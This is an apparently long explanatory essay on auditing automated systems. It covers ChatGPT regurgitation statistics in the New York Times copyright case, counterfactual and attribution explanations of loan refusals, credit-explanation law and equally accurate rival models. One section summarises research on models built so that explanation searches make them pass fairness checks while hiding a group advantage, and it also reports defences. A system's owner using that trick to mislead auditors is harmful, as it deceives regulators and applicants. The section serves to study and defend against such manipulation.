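Suppose that ChatGPT reproduces an article in one chat per million. A random sample of 20 million should then contain about

20,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 20 cases

The actual number would vary by chance, but about 96% of such samples would contain between 12 and 29. The probability of finding none would be roughly e⁻²⁰, or one in 500 million.

Finding none would therefore rule out a rate of one per million but would not prove that the rate was zero. For a rate p, the chance of finding no cases in the sample is about e^(−20,000,000p). Setting this to 5% gives p of about 3/20,000,000, or one in 6.7 million, so an auditor could say with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that. Ten billion chats might still contain up to 1,500 cases.

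OpenAI's test found no regurgitation in 68,000 outputs, which is less impressive than it sounds. By the same calculation, that result is compatible with a regurgitation rate of up to 44 per million, even if the outputs were independent.

In fact, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim cases in the 20 million chats, or 1.2 per million. Allowing for chance, the rate in the chats from which the sample came is probably between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. The experts for the Times and the Daily News group of newspapers arrived at almost the same figure, 1.1 per million. (The expert for The Intercept reported 0.02 per million. That would be less than half a chat in 20 million, so this expert must have searched a larger set.)

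A rate of 1.2 per million is very low for any one chat, but ChatGPT has produced tens of billions of chats, and ten billion at that rate would include about 12,000 with copied text. Most chats also have nothing to do with news. Before anyone had searched the sample, the publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats would be relevant to their claims (200 to 1,200 in 20 million). If that was right, the 24 cases are 2% to 12% of the relevant chats. OpenAI's percentage is a fair measure of how often ChatGPT copies text across all chats, but it is misleading about how often this happens when someone asks about an article.

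The longest copied passages that OpenAI's brief mentions are only 29 and 43 words, though, far short of a free copy of an article. With the generous 90% guessing rate above, a model would get 29 words in a row right about 5% of the time.

### Chats missing from the sample

These estimates assume that the sample is random and that the experts found every case in it. The publishers dispute both assumptions. In July 2026, the Times and the other publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They say OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of the chats they had selected, and went on deleting logs after Wang ordered it to keep them. They also say the first version of the sample had 19 billion redactions. Wang called that version unusable, and OpenAI produced a less redacted one in January 2026. According to the publishers,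 the remaining redactions cover some of their names and web domains, which makes copied articles harder to find.

Accounting for the replaced chats alone probably could not make copied text common. If those 2 million chats had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, at 12 per million rather than 1.2, they would have included 24 cases, and the other 18 million about 22. The corrected rate would be 2.3 per million, about double the original.

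It is much harder to correct for kinds of chat that the sample excludes. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and business customers' chats on ChatGPT Enterprise. People who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete the chat afterwards, or they might not bother. A larger sample of the same kind would not show which is true. OpenAI says that keeping chats users had chosen to delete would have violated their privacy.

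The sample may also understate how much copied text the model would have produced without OpenAI's safeguards. A filter can stop copied text from reaching users without reducing how much the model has memorised. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced such a filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

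So far, the older logs do not seem to have revealed much more copying. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports 68 alleged cases in 108 million chats, apparently counting the original sample and the older logs together. Even if all 68 came from the older logs, the rate there would be under 0.8 per million. However, that total covers only the experts' opening reports, and the experts may not all have defined copying the same way.

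As a penalty, the publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to treat it as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. They still want to use the sample to show how ChatGPT works. These requests are compatible because a single chat can prove that ChatGPT did something once, however the court obtained it, while estimating how often it happens requires a representative sample. If the court agreed to the penalty, it would be accepting a claim about frequency that the surviving evidence might not be able to establish.

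### Whether a court needs the prompt

Exhibit J came from prompts that the Times's side wrote, and the logs record what users typed, so for most questions in this case the court does not need to use Bayes' rule to find the most probable prompt. Ranking possible prompts would be useful mainly if someone found a copied article with no record of how it was made.

The publishers' main claim is that OpenAI infringed copyright when it collected their articles and trained models on them. This claim doesn't depend on prompts, and the best evidence for it is the training data. The Times and the Daily News group compare each article with the text in OpenAI's datasets. They ask for judgment without a trial on an article only if 80% of its three-word sequences appear there and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Exhibit J was an indirect way to show the same thing before the publishers had access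 to the data.

When a plaintiff claims that an output itself infringes copyright, the court compares the output with the original. Stein did this in October 2025 in a related case that authors had brought against OpenAI. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that he considered outputs the authors had submitted, and Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* reports his conclusion that a reasonable jury could find them substantially similar to the books. This early ruling let the claim go ahead but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

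Similarity doesn't show how the text got into the output. A user may have pasted the article into the chat and asked ChatGPT to repeat it, the model may have memorised the article in training, or ChatGPT may have fetched it from the web, which it has been able to do since 2023. All three could produce the same paragraph, but the legal arguments about them differ. For example, the Wikimedia Foundation has told the court that training was probably lawful but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). To tell the three apart, the court would need a record of the prompt and of any pages ChatGPT fetched. The publishers say that the 88 million older logs contain no chats with fetched pages, so those logs cannot help with the third possibility.

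Prompts also matter to OpenAI's main defence, *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission. One factor courts weigh is the effect on the market for the original. A prompt that only a hired expert would write is weak evidence that readers are using ChatGPT instead of buying a subscription. The logs are much better evidence of this than Exhibit J. The publishers also argue that ChatGPT competes with them by answering readers' questions without copying their words, so the logs are not the only evidence. OpenAI maintains that anyone may use facts. It adds that a claim about any particular output would need its own infringement analysis, so even a precise rate of regurgitation would not decide whether a given passage was unlawful.

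Responsibility for a copied passage depends on the rules of liability, not on the rate. If a user types the opening of an article and asks for the rest, the request and the model's training may both be necessary causes of the output, and those rules determine whether the user, OpenAI or both are responsible.

The publishers have held back their claims against OpenAI about outputs until the court decides on the penalties. In September 2026, both sides asked the court to rule without a trial on other parts of the case, including whether training was fair use. Rijo reported on November 2 that Stein had yet to rule. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), he was expected to decide within months whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027.

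## A refused loan: several changes that would each have reversed it

An auditor can know the input, the model and the output exactly and still have several correct explanations to choose from. Researchers often illustrate this with a refused loan. The choice also has legal consequences because US and EU law both give people some right to an explanation of a credit decision.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the rule

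score = 0.04 × income + 0.1 × savings − 0.05 × debt

where the amounts are in thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who scores 3 or more. One applicant has an income of 50, savings of 10 and a debt of 20. The score is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the lender refuses. Any one of these changes would have raised it to 3:

- 25 more income
- 10 more savings
- no debt

So would many combinations, such as 10 more income together with 6 more savings. If a is the increase in income, b the increase in savings and c the reduction in debt, every solution of

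0.04a + 0.1b + 0.05c = 1

gives a true counterfactual explanation. As with the two numbers that added up to 10, there is one equation and more than one unknown. Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *Why Here and Not There?*, observe that most explanation methods ignore this problem, and that it is not clear which explanations, or how many, a user should see.

### How the distance measure decides

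The most common answer is to report the nearest change. Wachter and colleagues write the search for it as

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the score of the altered version and y′ is the target score, which is 3 in this case. The formula adds a misfit and a penalty, like the one for noisy data, except that the number λ weights the misfit instead of the penalty. The software finds the best x′, increases λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

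Suppose only income can change, and we measure distance as the change, a, divided by 30. We then minimise λ(0.04a − 1)² + a/30, and at the minimum the score is about 0.42/λ short of 3. The search stops at a score of 2.58 with λ = 1, 2.96 with λ = 10, and 2.996 with λ = 100.

The three changes in the list all reach 3 exactly, so the first part of the formula is zero for each, whatever λ is. They can differ only in the distance term. This table gives the distances in raw units and then divided by each feature's typical spread among applicants.

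| Change | Raw distance | Typical spread | Distance in spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 25 | 25 | 30 | 0.83 |
| Savings up by 10 | 10 | 4 | 2.50 |
| Debt down by 20 | 20 | 15 | 1.33 |

In raw units the nearest change is to savings. Measured in spreads, it is to income, and savings come last.

Comparing the changes in raw units is hard to defend, because the result depends on how the lender keeps its records. If the lender recorded savings in hundreds of dollars and everything else in thousands, the change in savings would be 100 instead of 10, and it would go from the nearest change to the farthest.

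Dividing by spread avoids that problem, but spread can be measured in more than one way. Wachter and colleagues suggest the *median absolute deviation*. Take five applicants with savings of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 100. The median is 10, the distances from it are 8, 4, 0, 4 and 90, and the median of those distances is 4. The standard deviation, a more familiar measure, is 37 because of the one rich applicant. If the lender used 37 for savings and kept the other two spreads, the change in savings would have a distance of 0.27 and again be the nearest.

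The nearest solution also depends on whether the distance adds up absolute or squared changes. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones. With raw squared distances, the nearest solution for this applicant is roughly 2.8 more income, 7.1 more savings and 3.5 less debt. Wachter and colleagues prefer adding up absolute changes, which usually alters fewer features, because people can understand and remember an explanation with a single change.

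They tested several measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student they looked for the nearest change that would give an average prediction. These are the results for one student whose prediction was below average:

| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (Student's real data) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
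| Squared, raw units | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared, scaled by spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute, scaled by spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Every row uses the same network and student. A grade average of 8.4 is impossible on the usual four-point scale, so the raw measure is the worst of the three. The other two are reasonable, but only one changes the student's earlier grades.

The distance is a form of regularization, so someone has to choose it.

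### Whose interest each rule serves

A lender can calculate the nearest change, measured in spreads, from its own records without learning anything more about the applicant. But typical spreads have little to do with how hard a change is for a person to make. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, give an example in which a year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders might give the same person different explanations for no reason that matters to that person.

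Another rule is to choose the most plausible change, meaning one that would give the applicant a profile a real person could have. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) describes a search that combines distance with separate conditions for plausibility and diversity. If the lender has many customers with an income of about 50 and no debt, but hardly any with that income and savings of 20, this rule would favour clearing the debt. It rules out advice like the grade average of 8.4 for everyone. But "plausible" usually means common in the lender's data, so the rule probably works better for typical applicants than for people in unusual circumstances.

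Applicants who want to try again presumably want to know which change is easiest. Someone who can put aside $500 a month would need 20 months to save another $10,000 and 40 months to pay off $20,000. Someone with a job offer at $75,000 could make the change in income within weeks. The lender usually does not know which situation an applicant is in. Barocas and colleagues point out that it would need details of the applicant's health, family and plans to find out. They call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to give advice that respects their choices.

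The lender could instead offer several explanations and let the applicant choose, which Wachter and colleagues favour in many situations. Artelt, Schulz and Hammer call a set of explanations diverse if each changes different features, and the three in the list qualify because they share no features. Offering such a set is probably the best rule for applicants, and it also gives anyone who wants to contest the decision more to check.

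It costs the lender some secrecy. The three changes each close the same gap, so the weights on income, savings and debt must be in the ratio 1/25 to 1/10 to 1/20, which is 4 to 10 to 5. With those weights the applicant's own total is

4 × 50 + 10 × 10 − 5 × 20 = 200

and 25 more income adds 100, so the lender must approve at 300. That is the lender's entire rule multiplied by 100. Anyone who knows that the rule is a weighted sum can therefore reconstruct it from three sentences in a letter. A neural network would give away much less with each explanation, but Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist diverse sets and interactive tools for this reason.

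A lender that can choose its own rule can choose one that favours itself. If it sells savings accounts, it might prefer to tell people to save. Barocas and colleagues describe a less obvious case. Lenders set the interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend, so an explanation has to be about how to get a loan at a particular rate. The lender could pick the rate that earns it the most, and the applicant might never learn that a different change would have led to a cheaper loan.

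### When the applicant follows the advice

Explanations of this kind change one number and hold the rest fixed, which an applicant may not be able to do. Suppose our applicant reads that the lender would have approved someone with no debt, and uses the $10,000 of savings to pay off half the debt. Savings are now 0 and debt is 10, so the score is 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The explanation was true, but the most obvious first step toward acting on it left the applicant worse off.

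The opposite can happen too. An applicant who borrows another $20,000 and puts it in a savings account has savings of 30 and a debt of 40. The score is then 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, and the lender approves the loan even though the applicant is no richer than before.

Barocas and colleagues discuss both problems. In one of their examples, a person learns that a higher income would help and moves to a better-paid job. But the lender also considers length of employment, which the explanation did not mention, and changing jobs resets it to zero. An explanation that leaves out what the applicant must not change can lead to a second refusal.

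They add that an explanation does not account for the rest of a person's life. Staying in a job to build up length of employment may help someone get credit but still be bad advice if they need another employer's health insurance.

They also list properties that the model itself may lack. More of a good thing may not always help: a model could learn that people with two to four years in a job are good customers and people with five or more are not. An applicant who overshoots the recommended figure would then fail again. The model may also change. Lenders retrain their models regularly, and if this one raised its threshold to 3.2 while the applicant was saving, a score of 3 would no longer be enough. Wachter and colleagues have proposed that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, which the lender would have to keep even after such a change. (A more technical approach is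 to look for one explanation that holds for several models at once, as Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2022), in *One Explanation to Rule them All*, do for sensors in a water network.)

A true explanation can also leave out something important. In the law school experiment, under the best-scaled measure, the explanations for three white students mentioned only the exam score. For two Black students, the nearest change included both a different exam score and being white. This is good evidence that the network's predictions for those two depended on race. Wachter and colleagues stress that an explanation that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race made no difference, so the white students' predictions may have depended on it too. A rule that favours changes people can make would leave out more, because its explanations would never mention race.

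At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want decision makers to disclose how they generate their explanations. For our applicant, that could be one sentence saying that several changes would have reversed the refusal and that the lender picked the smallest relative to the spread among applicants. The applicant would then know that the lender had chosen among possible explanations, although disclosing the choice would not make it correct.

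### Models that mislead the search

A model's owner can manipulate its explanations even when the owner applies a standard explanation method without tampering with it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks that passed a common fairness check while giving one group a hidden advantage.

The check compares how far refused women and refused men are from approval, using the average distance to the counterfactual that the software finds. Popular methods start from a person's real data and change it step by step in whichever direction lowers the value of a formula like the one from Wachter and colleagues. When the formula has many low points, the search can stop at one far from the lowest, and a slightly different start can lead to a different counterfactual.

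Slack and colleagues deliberately designed a model so that searches starting from people's real data found only large changes that would reverse a refusal, for both groups. If the model's owner first made a small, fixed adjustment to the favoured group's data, searches for that group found small changes instead. In one illustration, the adjustment altered a man's age by half a year.

They tested this on German Credit, a standard loan dataset, and on Communities and Crime, which they used to predict violent crime in US communities. The effect was strongest on the crime data with Wachter and colleagues' method. Majority-Black communities were on average 35.7 away from a favourable prediction and other communities 35.3, so the model looked fair. After the hidden change, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what it had been. The model was 80.9% accurate, compared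 with 81.2% for an unmodified one, so its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On the loan data, the hidden change roughly halved the favoured group's distance.

Adding random noise to the starting point was the most effective defence. It reduced the advantage to a factor of 1.2, though the model's accuracy also fell to about 75%. Searching over fewer features and using a smaller model also helped.

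These were deliberate attacks on benchmark data, and the attacker had to know which search method the auditor would use. They would not work on our lender's rule, because the rule is a weighted sum and the search can't get stuck in a local minimum. But an auditor examining a neural network should not assume that the software found the nearest change. Starting the search from many points and comparing the results may help.

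### Why scores may not predict what a change would do

Instead of describing changes, a lender could use feature attribution, which gives each feature a score. Many attribution methods have two properties that make their scores look trustworthy. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs. It is *linear* if every feature gets the score its own function would have received alone whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. The game-theory method SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

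For our lender's rule, take as the baseline an average applicant with an income of 55, savings of 14 and a debt of 14, who scores 2.9. The refused applicant's scores are then

- income: 0.04 × (50 − 55) = −0.2
- savings: 0.1 × (10 − 14) = −0.4
- debt: −0.05 × (20 − 14) = −0.3

and they add up to −0.9, the difference between 2 and 2.9. These scores are informative. Dividing the score for savings by the difference in savings gives −0.4/−4 = 0.1, which is exactly what another $1,000 of savings would add.

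That calculation works because the rule is a weighted sum. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for more flexible models, complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than guessing when predicting how the output responds to small changes.

Two functions of one feature are enough to illustrate the problem:

f(t) = t and g(t) = 3t − 2t²

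The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Both functions equal 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. There is only one feature, so a complete method must attribute the whole difference to it, giving a score of 1 in both cases. But at 1 the slope of f is 1, while the slope of g, 3 − 4t, is −1. If t rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. If t stands for savings, an applicant who sees a score of +1 would naturally conclude that saving more would help, but under g it would lower the output.

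Suppose a user has only the score and must decide whether the output is rising or falling. When the score is 1, the user answers "falling" with some probability q. The user is then right with probability 1 − q if the model is f and q if it is g. These probabilities always add up to 1, so on average across the two models the user does no better than a coin flip.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem generalises this. They treat the user's decision as a test between two possible behaviours of the model near an input. The test's *specificity* is the probability that it accepts the first behaviour when that is the true one, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it rejects the first behaviour when the second is true. Both are for the worst case among the models in question. For any test that uses only the scores from a complete and linear method,

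specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

To prove it, they show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. A flexible model can behave one way near the input and quite differently farther away, where the baseline has some of its reference points. Changing the model there changes the score without affecting its behaviour near the input. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still have identical scores, as f and g do.

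The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough to bend in this way, including typical neural networks. It covers the worst case, so it does not imply that scores are useless for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages. For a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient, and a range of baselines, the sign of the score does not match the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

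The researchers then ran experiments on eight datasets, of which five were tables of figures, including one about credit approval, and three were collections of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and tested the explanation methods on 20 examples per network. One task was to determine which would increase the output, raising a feature or lowering it. The other was to determine whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To find the right answers, they moved the feature up and down by up to 10% of its range and ran the model each time.

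SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods such as LIME and the *gradient*, which is the model's slope at the input, sometimes did much better. The gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, so it would have told them apart. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. This suggests that the theorem describes a practical problem and not only strange models built for a proof, although the networks were small.

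The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask a precise question and answer it by running the model. To find out whether 5% more savings would change the output, one can try various increases up to 5% and look. They give a formula for how many tries this takes if the output cannot change faster than the input. To detect an effect of at least 1% from a change of up to 5% in one feature, n random tries succeed with probability

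1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

so five tries are enough for 92%. The number grows exponentially when several features can change together, and for ten features they estimate about 20,000 tries. That is cheap for a lender with its own model. It is out of reach for an applicant, who gets one decision per application.

### What an outside auditor can verify

People who cannot run the model might still pool their letters. A consumer group could collect thousands of decisions and their explanations, then check whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many decisions the group would need.

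An explanation here is a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within some region around a person. For instance, a lender might claim that it refuses everyone with figures similar to the applicant's unless they have savings of at least 20. An auditor can test this by finding other people in the same region and counting how often the rule wrongly predicts the lender's decision. The explanation fails if its error rate exceeds a threshold, and the auditor wants to know what share of all explanations fail.

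However, the auditor may find nobody else in the region. If it contains one applicant in 10,000, then 5,000 decisions will include an average of 0.5 applicants from it. To get 20, the auditor would need about 200,000 decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that combining weak evidence from many regions does not, in general, overcome this limit. For any auditing method, there is some model and set of explanations on which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless the number of decisions is roughly proportional to one divided by the smallest region's share of the population.

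With many features, the regions can be extremely small. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation with a straight boundary either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

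Real data may not be arranged like that, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations of ordinary tables with few features can be checked. Their framework also leaves out SHAP and similar methods, because it is unclear which region their scores describe. Explanations that pass the check can still mislead, because a rule may match the lender's decisions perfectly yet omit the feature the applicant most needed to know. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that in complex cases only an auditor with more access to the model can establish trust.

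An auditor who can submit invented applicants can check whether a counterfactual explanation is true. The auditor could test the statement about savings with one application, entering an income of 50, savings of 20 and a debt of 20 to see whether the lender approves. To judge whether savings were the right thing to mention, the auditor would also need to know how the lender chose which change to report.

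### What lenders have to tell applicants

US law required lenders to give reasons long before counterfactual explanations existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either state specific reasons for a refusal or tell applicants they can ask for them. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, applicants have 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

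The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. The comment requires lenders to disclose every *principal reason*, and each must be a factor they actually considered or scored. They do not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to be helpful.

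For lenders that use scoring systems, the interpretation accepts more than one way of selecting the reasons. One is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and to report the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below their average. Another makes the same comparison with all applicants. Suppose people just above our lender's pass mark have on average an income of 70, savings of 13 and a debt of 20, and use the earlier average applicant to represent everyone. The refused applicant's score is then lower by these amounts:

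| Factor | Compared with people just above the pass mark | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Savings | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Debt | 0 | 0.3 |

Income is the main reason under the first method, and savings is the main reason under the second. The first method gives no reason to mention debt, even though clearing it would have reversed the refusal. In this small example, a cautious lender could list all three factors. But a lender that scores dozens has to leave most of them out, so the choice of method affects what the applicant learns.

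Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons and counterfactual explanations serve different purposes. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most against an applicant, which may be ones the applicant cannot change. A counterfactual explanation describes changes that would have been enough to get the loan approved. An applicant who suspects discrimination probably needs the principal reasons, while one who plans to reapply needs a counterfactual explanation.

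In the US, the CFPB withdrew a 2023 circular in May 2025 that had told lenders using AI or complex models not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately reflect the real ones (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms. The withdrawals did not repeal Regulation B, and the official interpretation still requires the actual reasons, so a lender whose model is too complicated to explain has much the same duty as before, with less official advice on how to meet it.

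In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that this did not amount to a binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. The EU Court of Justice read it more generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. The case concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment.

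The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The Court's judgment cannot be appealed, and its reading of the GDPR applies throughout the EU.

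The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment does not specify which difference to report. Our lender could truthfully mention income, savings or debt. Unless it also had to explain how it chose, the applicant could not know that the answer depended on whether someone had divided by 4 or by 37.

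## Equally accurate models that explain the same person differently

The lender in the previous section used one scoring rule, but its developers could probably have built others that predicted repayment just as well. Under some of those rules, the lender would have refused the same applicant for a different reason.

For a simpler example, suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers, showing whether each one's savings and income were high or low and whether they repaid.

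| Savings | Income | Borrowers | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 45 | 43 |
| High | Low | 5 | 3 |
| Low | High | 5 | 3 |
| Low | Low | 45 | 5 |

Savings and income usually go together here, with a correlation of 0.8. One possible rule approves everyone with high savings and ignores income. Another uses only income. Each rule gets 88 of the 100 borrowers right, and both refuse an applicant with low savings and a low income. To be approved, that applicant would have needed higher savings under the first rule but a higher income under the second.

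The best rule for these data approves anyone with high savings or a high income, and it is right about 89. The other two are nearly as good, so they belong to the Rashomon set for a suitable tolerance:

R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f (a measure of its errors), L* is the lowest loss in the class, and ε is the tolerance. If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, L* is 0.11 and the savings and income rules both have a loss of 0.12, so the set includes both when ε = 0.01. When ε = 0.02, the set also includes a stricter rule that approves only people with both high savings and a high income, so raising only one of them would not be enough.

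Some researchers set the tolerance as a percentage of L* instead. One percent of 0.11 is 0.0011, which would exclude every rule here except the best one, so the meaning of "within 1%" depends on how the tolerance is defined.

The statistician Leo Breiman brought the idea into modelling in 2001, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review by Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025). The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Researchers call it *predictive multiplicity* when equally good models give a person different decisions, and *explanation multiplicity* when their explanations differ. The savings and income rules give different decisions to only 10 of the 100 borrowers, but different explanations to all 100.

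### Why correlated features matter

When two features rise and fall together, a model can put more weight on one and less on the other with little effect on its predictions. Take a linear model with two features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of ρ between them. Moving the weights away from their best values by d₁ and d₂ raises the average squared error by

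d₁² + 2ρd₁d₂ + d₂²

If this increase can be at most ε, d₁ can be at most √(ε/(1 − ρ²)) in either direction. Suppose ε is 0.04 and the best first weight is 0.3. Without correlation, the weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, it can be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.63, so the feature could help an applicant under one model and hurt them under another that is nearly as good.

In their 2022 paper *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel derived this effect for linear models and then measured disagreement in more complex ones. For each of three datasets, two on credit and one on car insurance claims, they trained 1,224 models of three types and kept the best 36. They also trained the best design 100 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random steps in training. They then computed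 SHAP-style scores for 1,000 people and compared the five most important features between pairs of models.

| Dataset | Top five differ, best 36 | Contradiction, best 36 | Top five differ, seed only | Contradiction, seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 90% | 55% | 67% | 9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 70% | 29% | 47% | 10% |
| Safe Driver | 89% | 24% | 61% | 0.6% |

A contradiction means that at least one top-five feature raised a person's predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other. Decisions were much more stable. When the threshold accepted half of all applicants, two models gave different decisions for only 4–13% of people.

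Two models' agreement about a person's risk was also a poor sign that they agreed about the reasons. On two of the three datasets, the two kinds of agreement were almost unrelated. Attribution scores depend on how a model's output changes as the inputs vary around a person's data, and two models can give the same output for that person but respond differently to the same changes.

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models on real driving scenes to identify which object had caused a car's action. They kept 100 tree-based models and 32 neural networks, all within 5% of the best of their type, and used SHAP to rank more than 40 features for each scene. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (1 if all rankings are identical), averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. Random rankings from 32 models would average about 0.03,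 so the networks' rankings had very little in common.

Spieker and colleagues found the models' agreement on the few most important features reassuring, with scores mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 on another measure. But that measure also counts every feature that neither model picked as an agreement. If two models each picked one of 42 features at random, they would agree on about 95% of the features. If the measure treats 50% as chance agreement, as the paper's description suggests, random picks would score 0.91.

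### When rival models matter to an auditor

If an auditor can query the deployed model and nobody has changed it, other equally accurate models don't affect what caused its output. If the lender uses the savings rule, low savings caused the refusal, even though the lender could have used the income rule. One fixed model can still have several counterfactual explanations, as the previous section showed. Spieker and colleagues suggest asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, rather than why this model made it. That is useful for studying a task, but an auditor with access to the deployed model would be giving up a question they could answer.

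An auditor without access to the lender's model may train a substitute on similar data. If the lender uses the savings rule and the substitute uses only income, the two are equally accurate and match on 90% of decisions. Yet an explanation based on the substitute would attribute refusals to income when income had nothing to do with them. One test application with high savings and a low income would tell the two models apart. Matching decisions on ordinary applicants are therefore weak evidence that a substitute relies on the same inputs as the lender's model, and the auditor should look for cases on which plausible models differ.

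Rival models also matter when people use a model to learn about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% of them treated the explanations as evidence about the data, such as what makes customers leave, and not only about the model.

To test this practice, they simulated 81 datasets, so they knew how each feature really affected the outcome. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another, and ranked each model's features with SHAP. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20, but some features varied far more. In one dataset, the feature that one model ranked first was 11th out of 20 in another.

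One remedy is a *consensus explanation*, which averages the scores from several good models. Wang and colleagues found that this better indicated whether features raised or lowered the outcome for SHAP, but serious errors remained on some datasets. In the lending example, averaging the savings and income rules would give each feature half the credit, which describes neither rule. A consensus is therefore unsuitable for explaining a particular lender's decision, even if it sometimes helps answer questions about borrowers in general.

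The amount of disagreement may be more useful than the average. Across the 81 datasets, agreement among the ten models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with how well the explanations recovered the true order of importance. For the direction of the effects, the correlation was only 0.33. Agreement among the models' predictions barely correlated with recovery of the order (0.09). An analyst can therefore treat conflicting rankings as a warning, but ten models trained on the same data could also agree on a mistake.

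### Advice that works under several models

Rival models also matter to applicants, because the lender may switch to one before they reapply. An applicant who saves more to satisfy the savings rule is no closer to approval if the lender has switched to the income rule. Raising both savings and income works under all four rules in the example, but it takes more effort.

Researchers call advice on how to reverse a decision *recourse*. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for recourse that works under every model in a given list h₁, …, hₙ:

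min over x, max over i, of ℓ(hᵢ(x), 1), with c(x₀, x) ≤ δ

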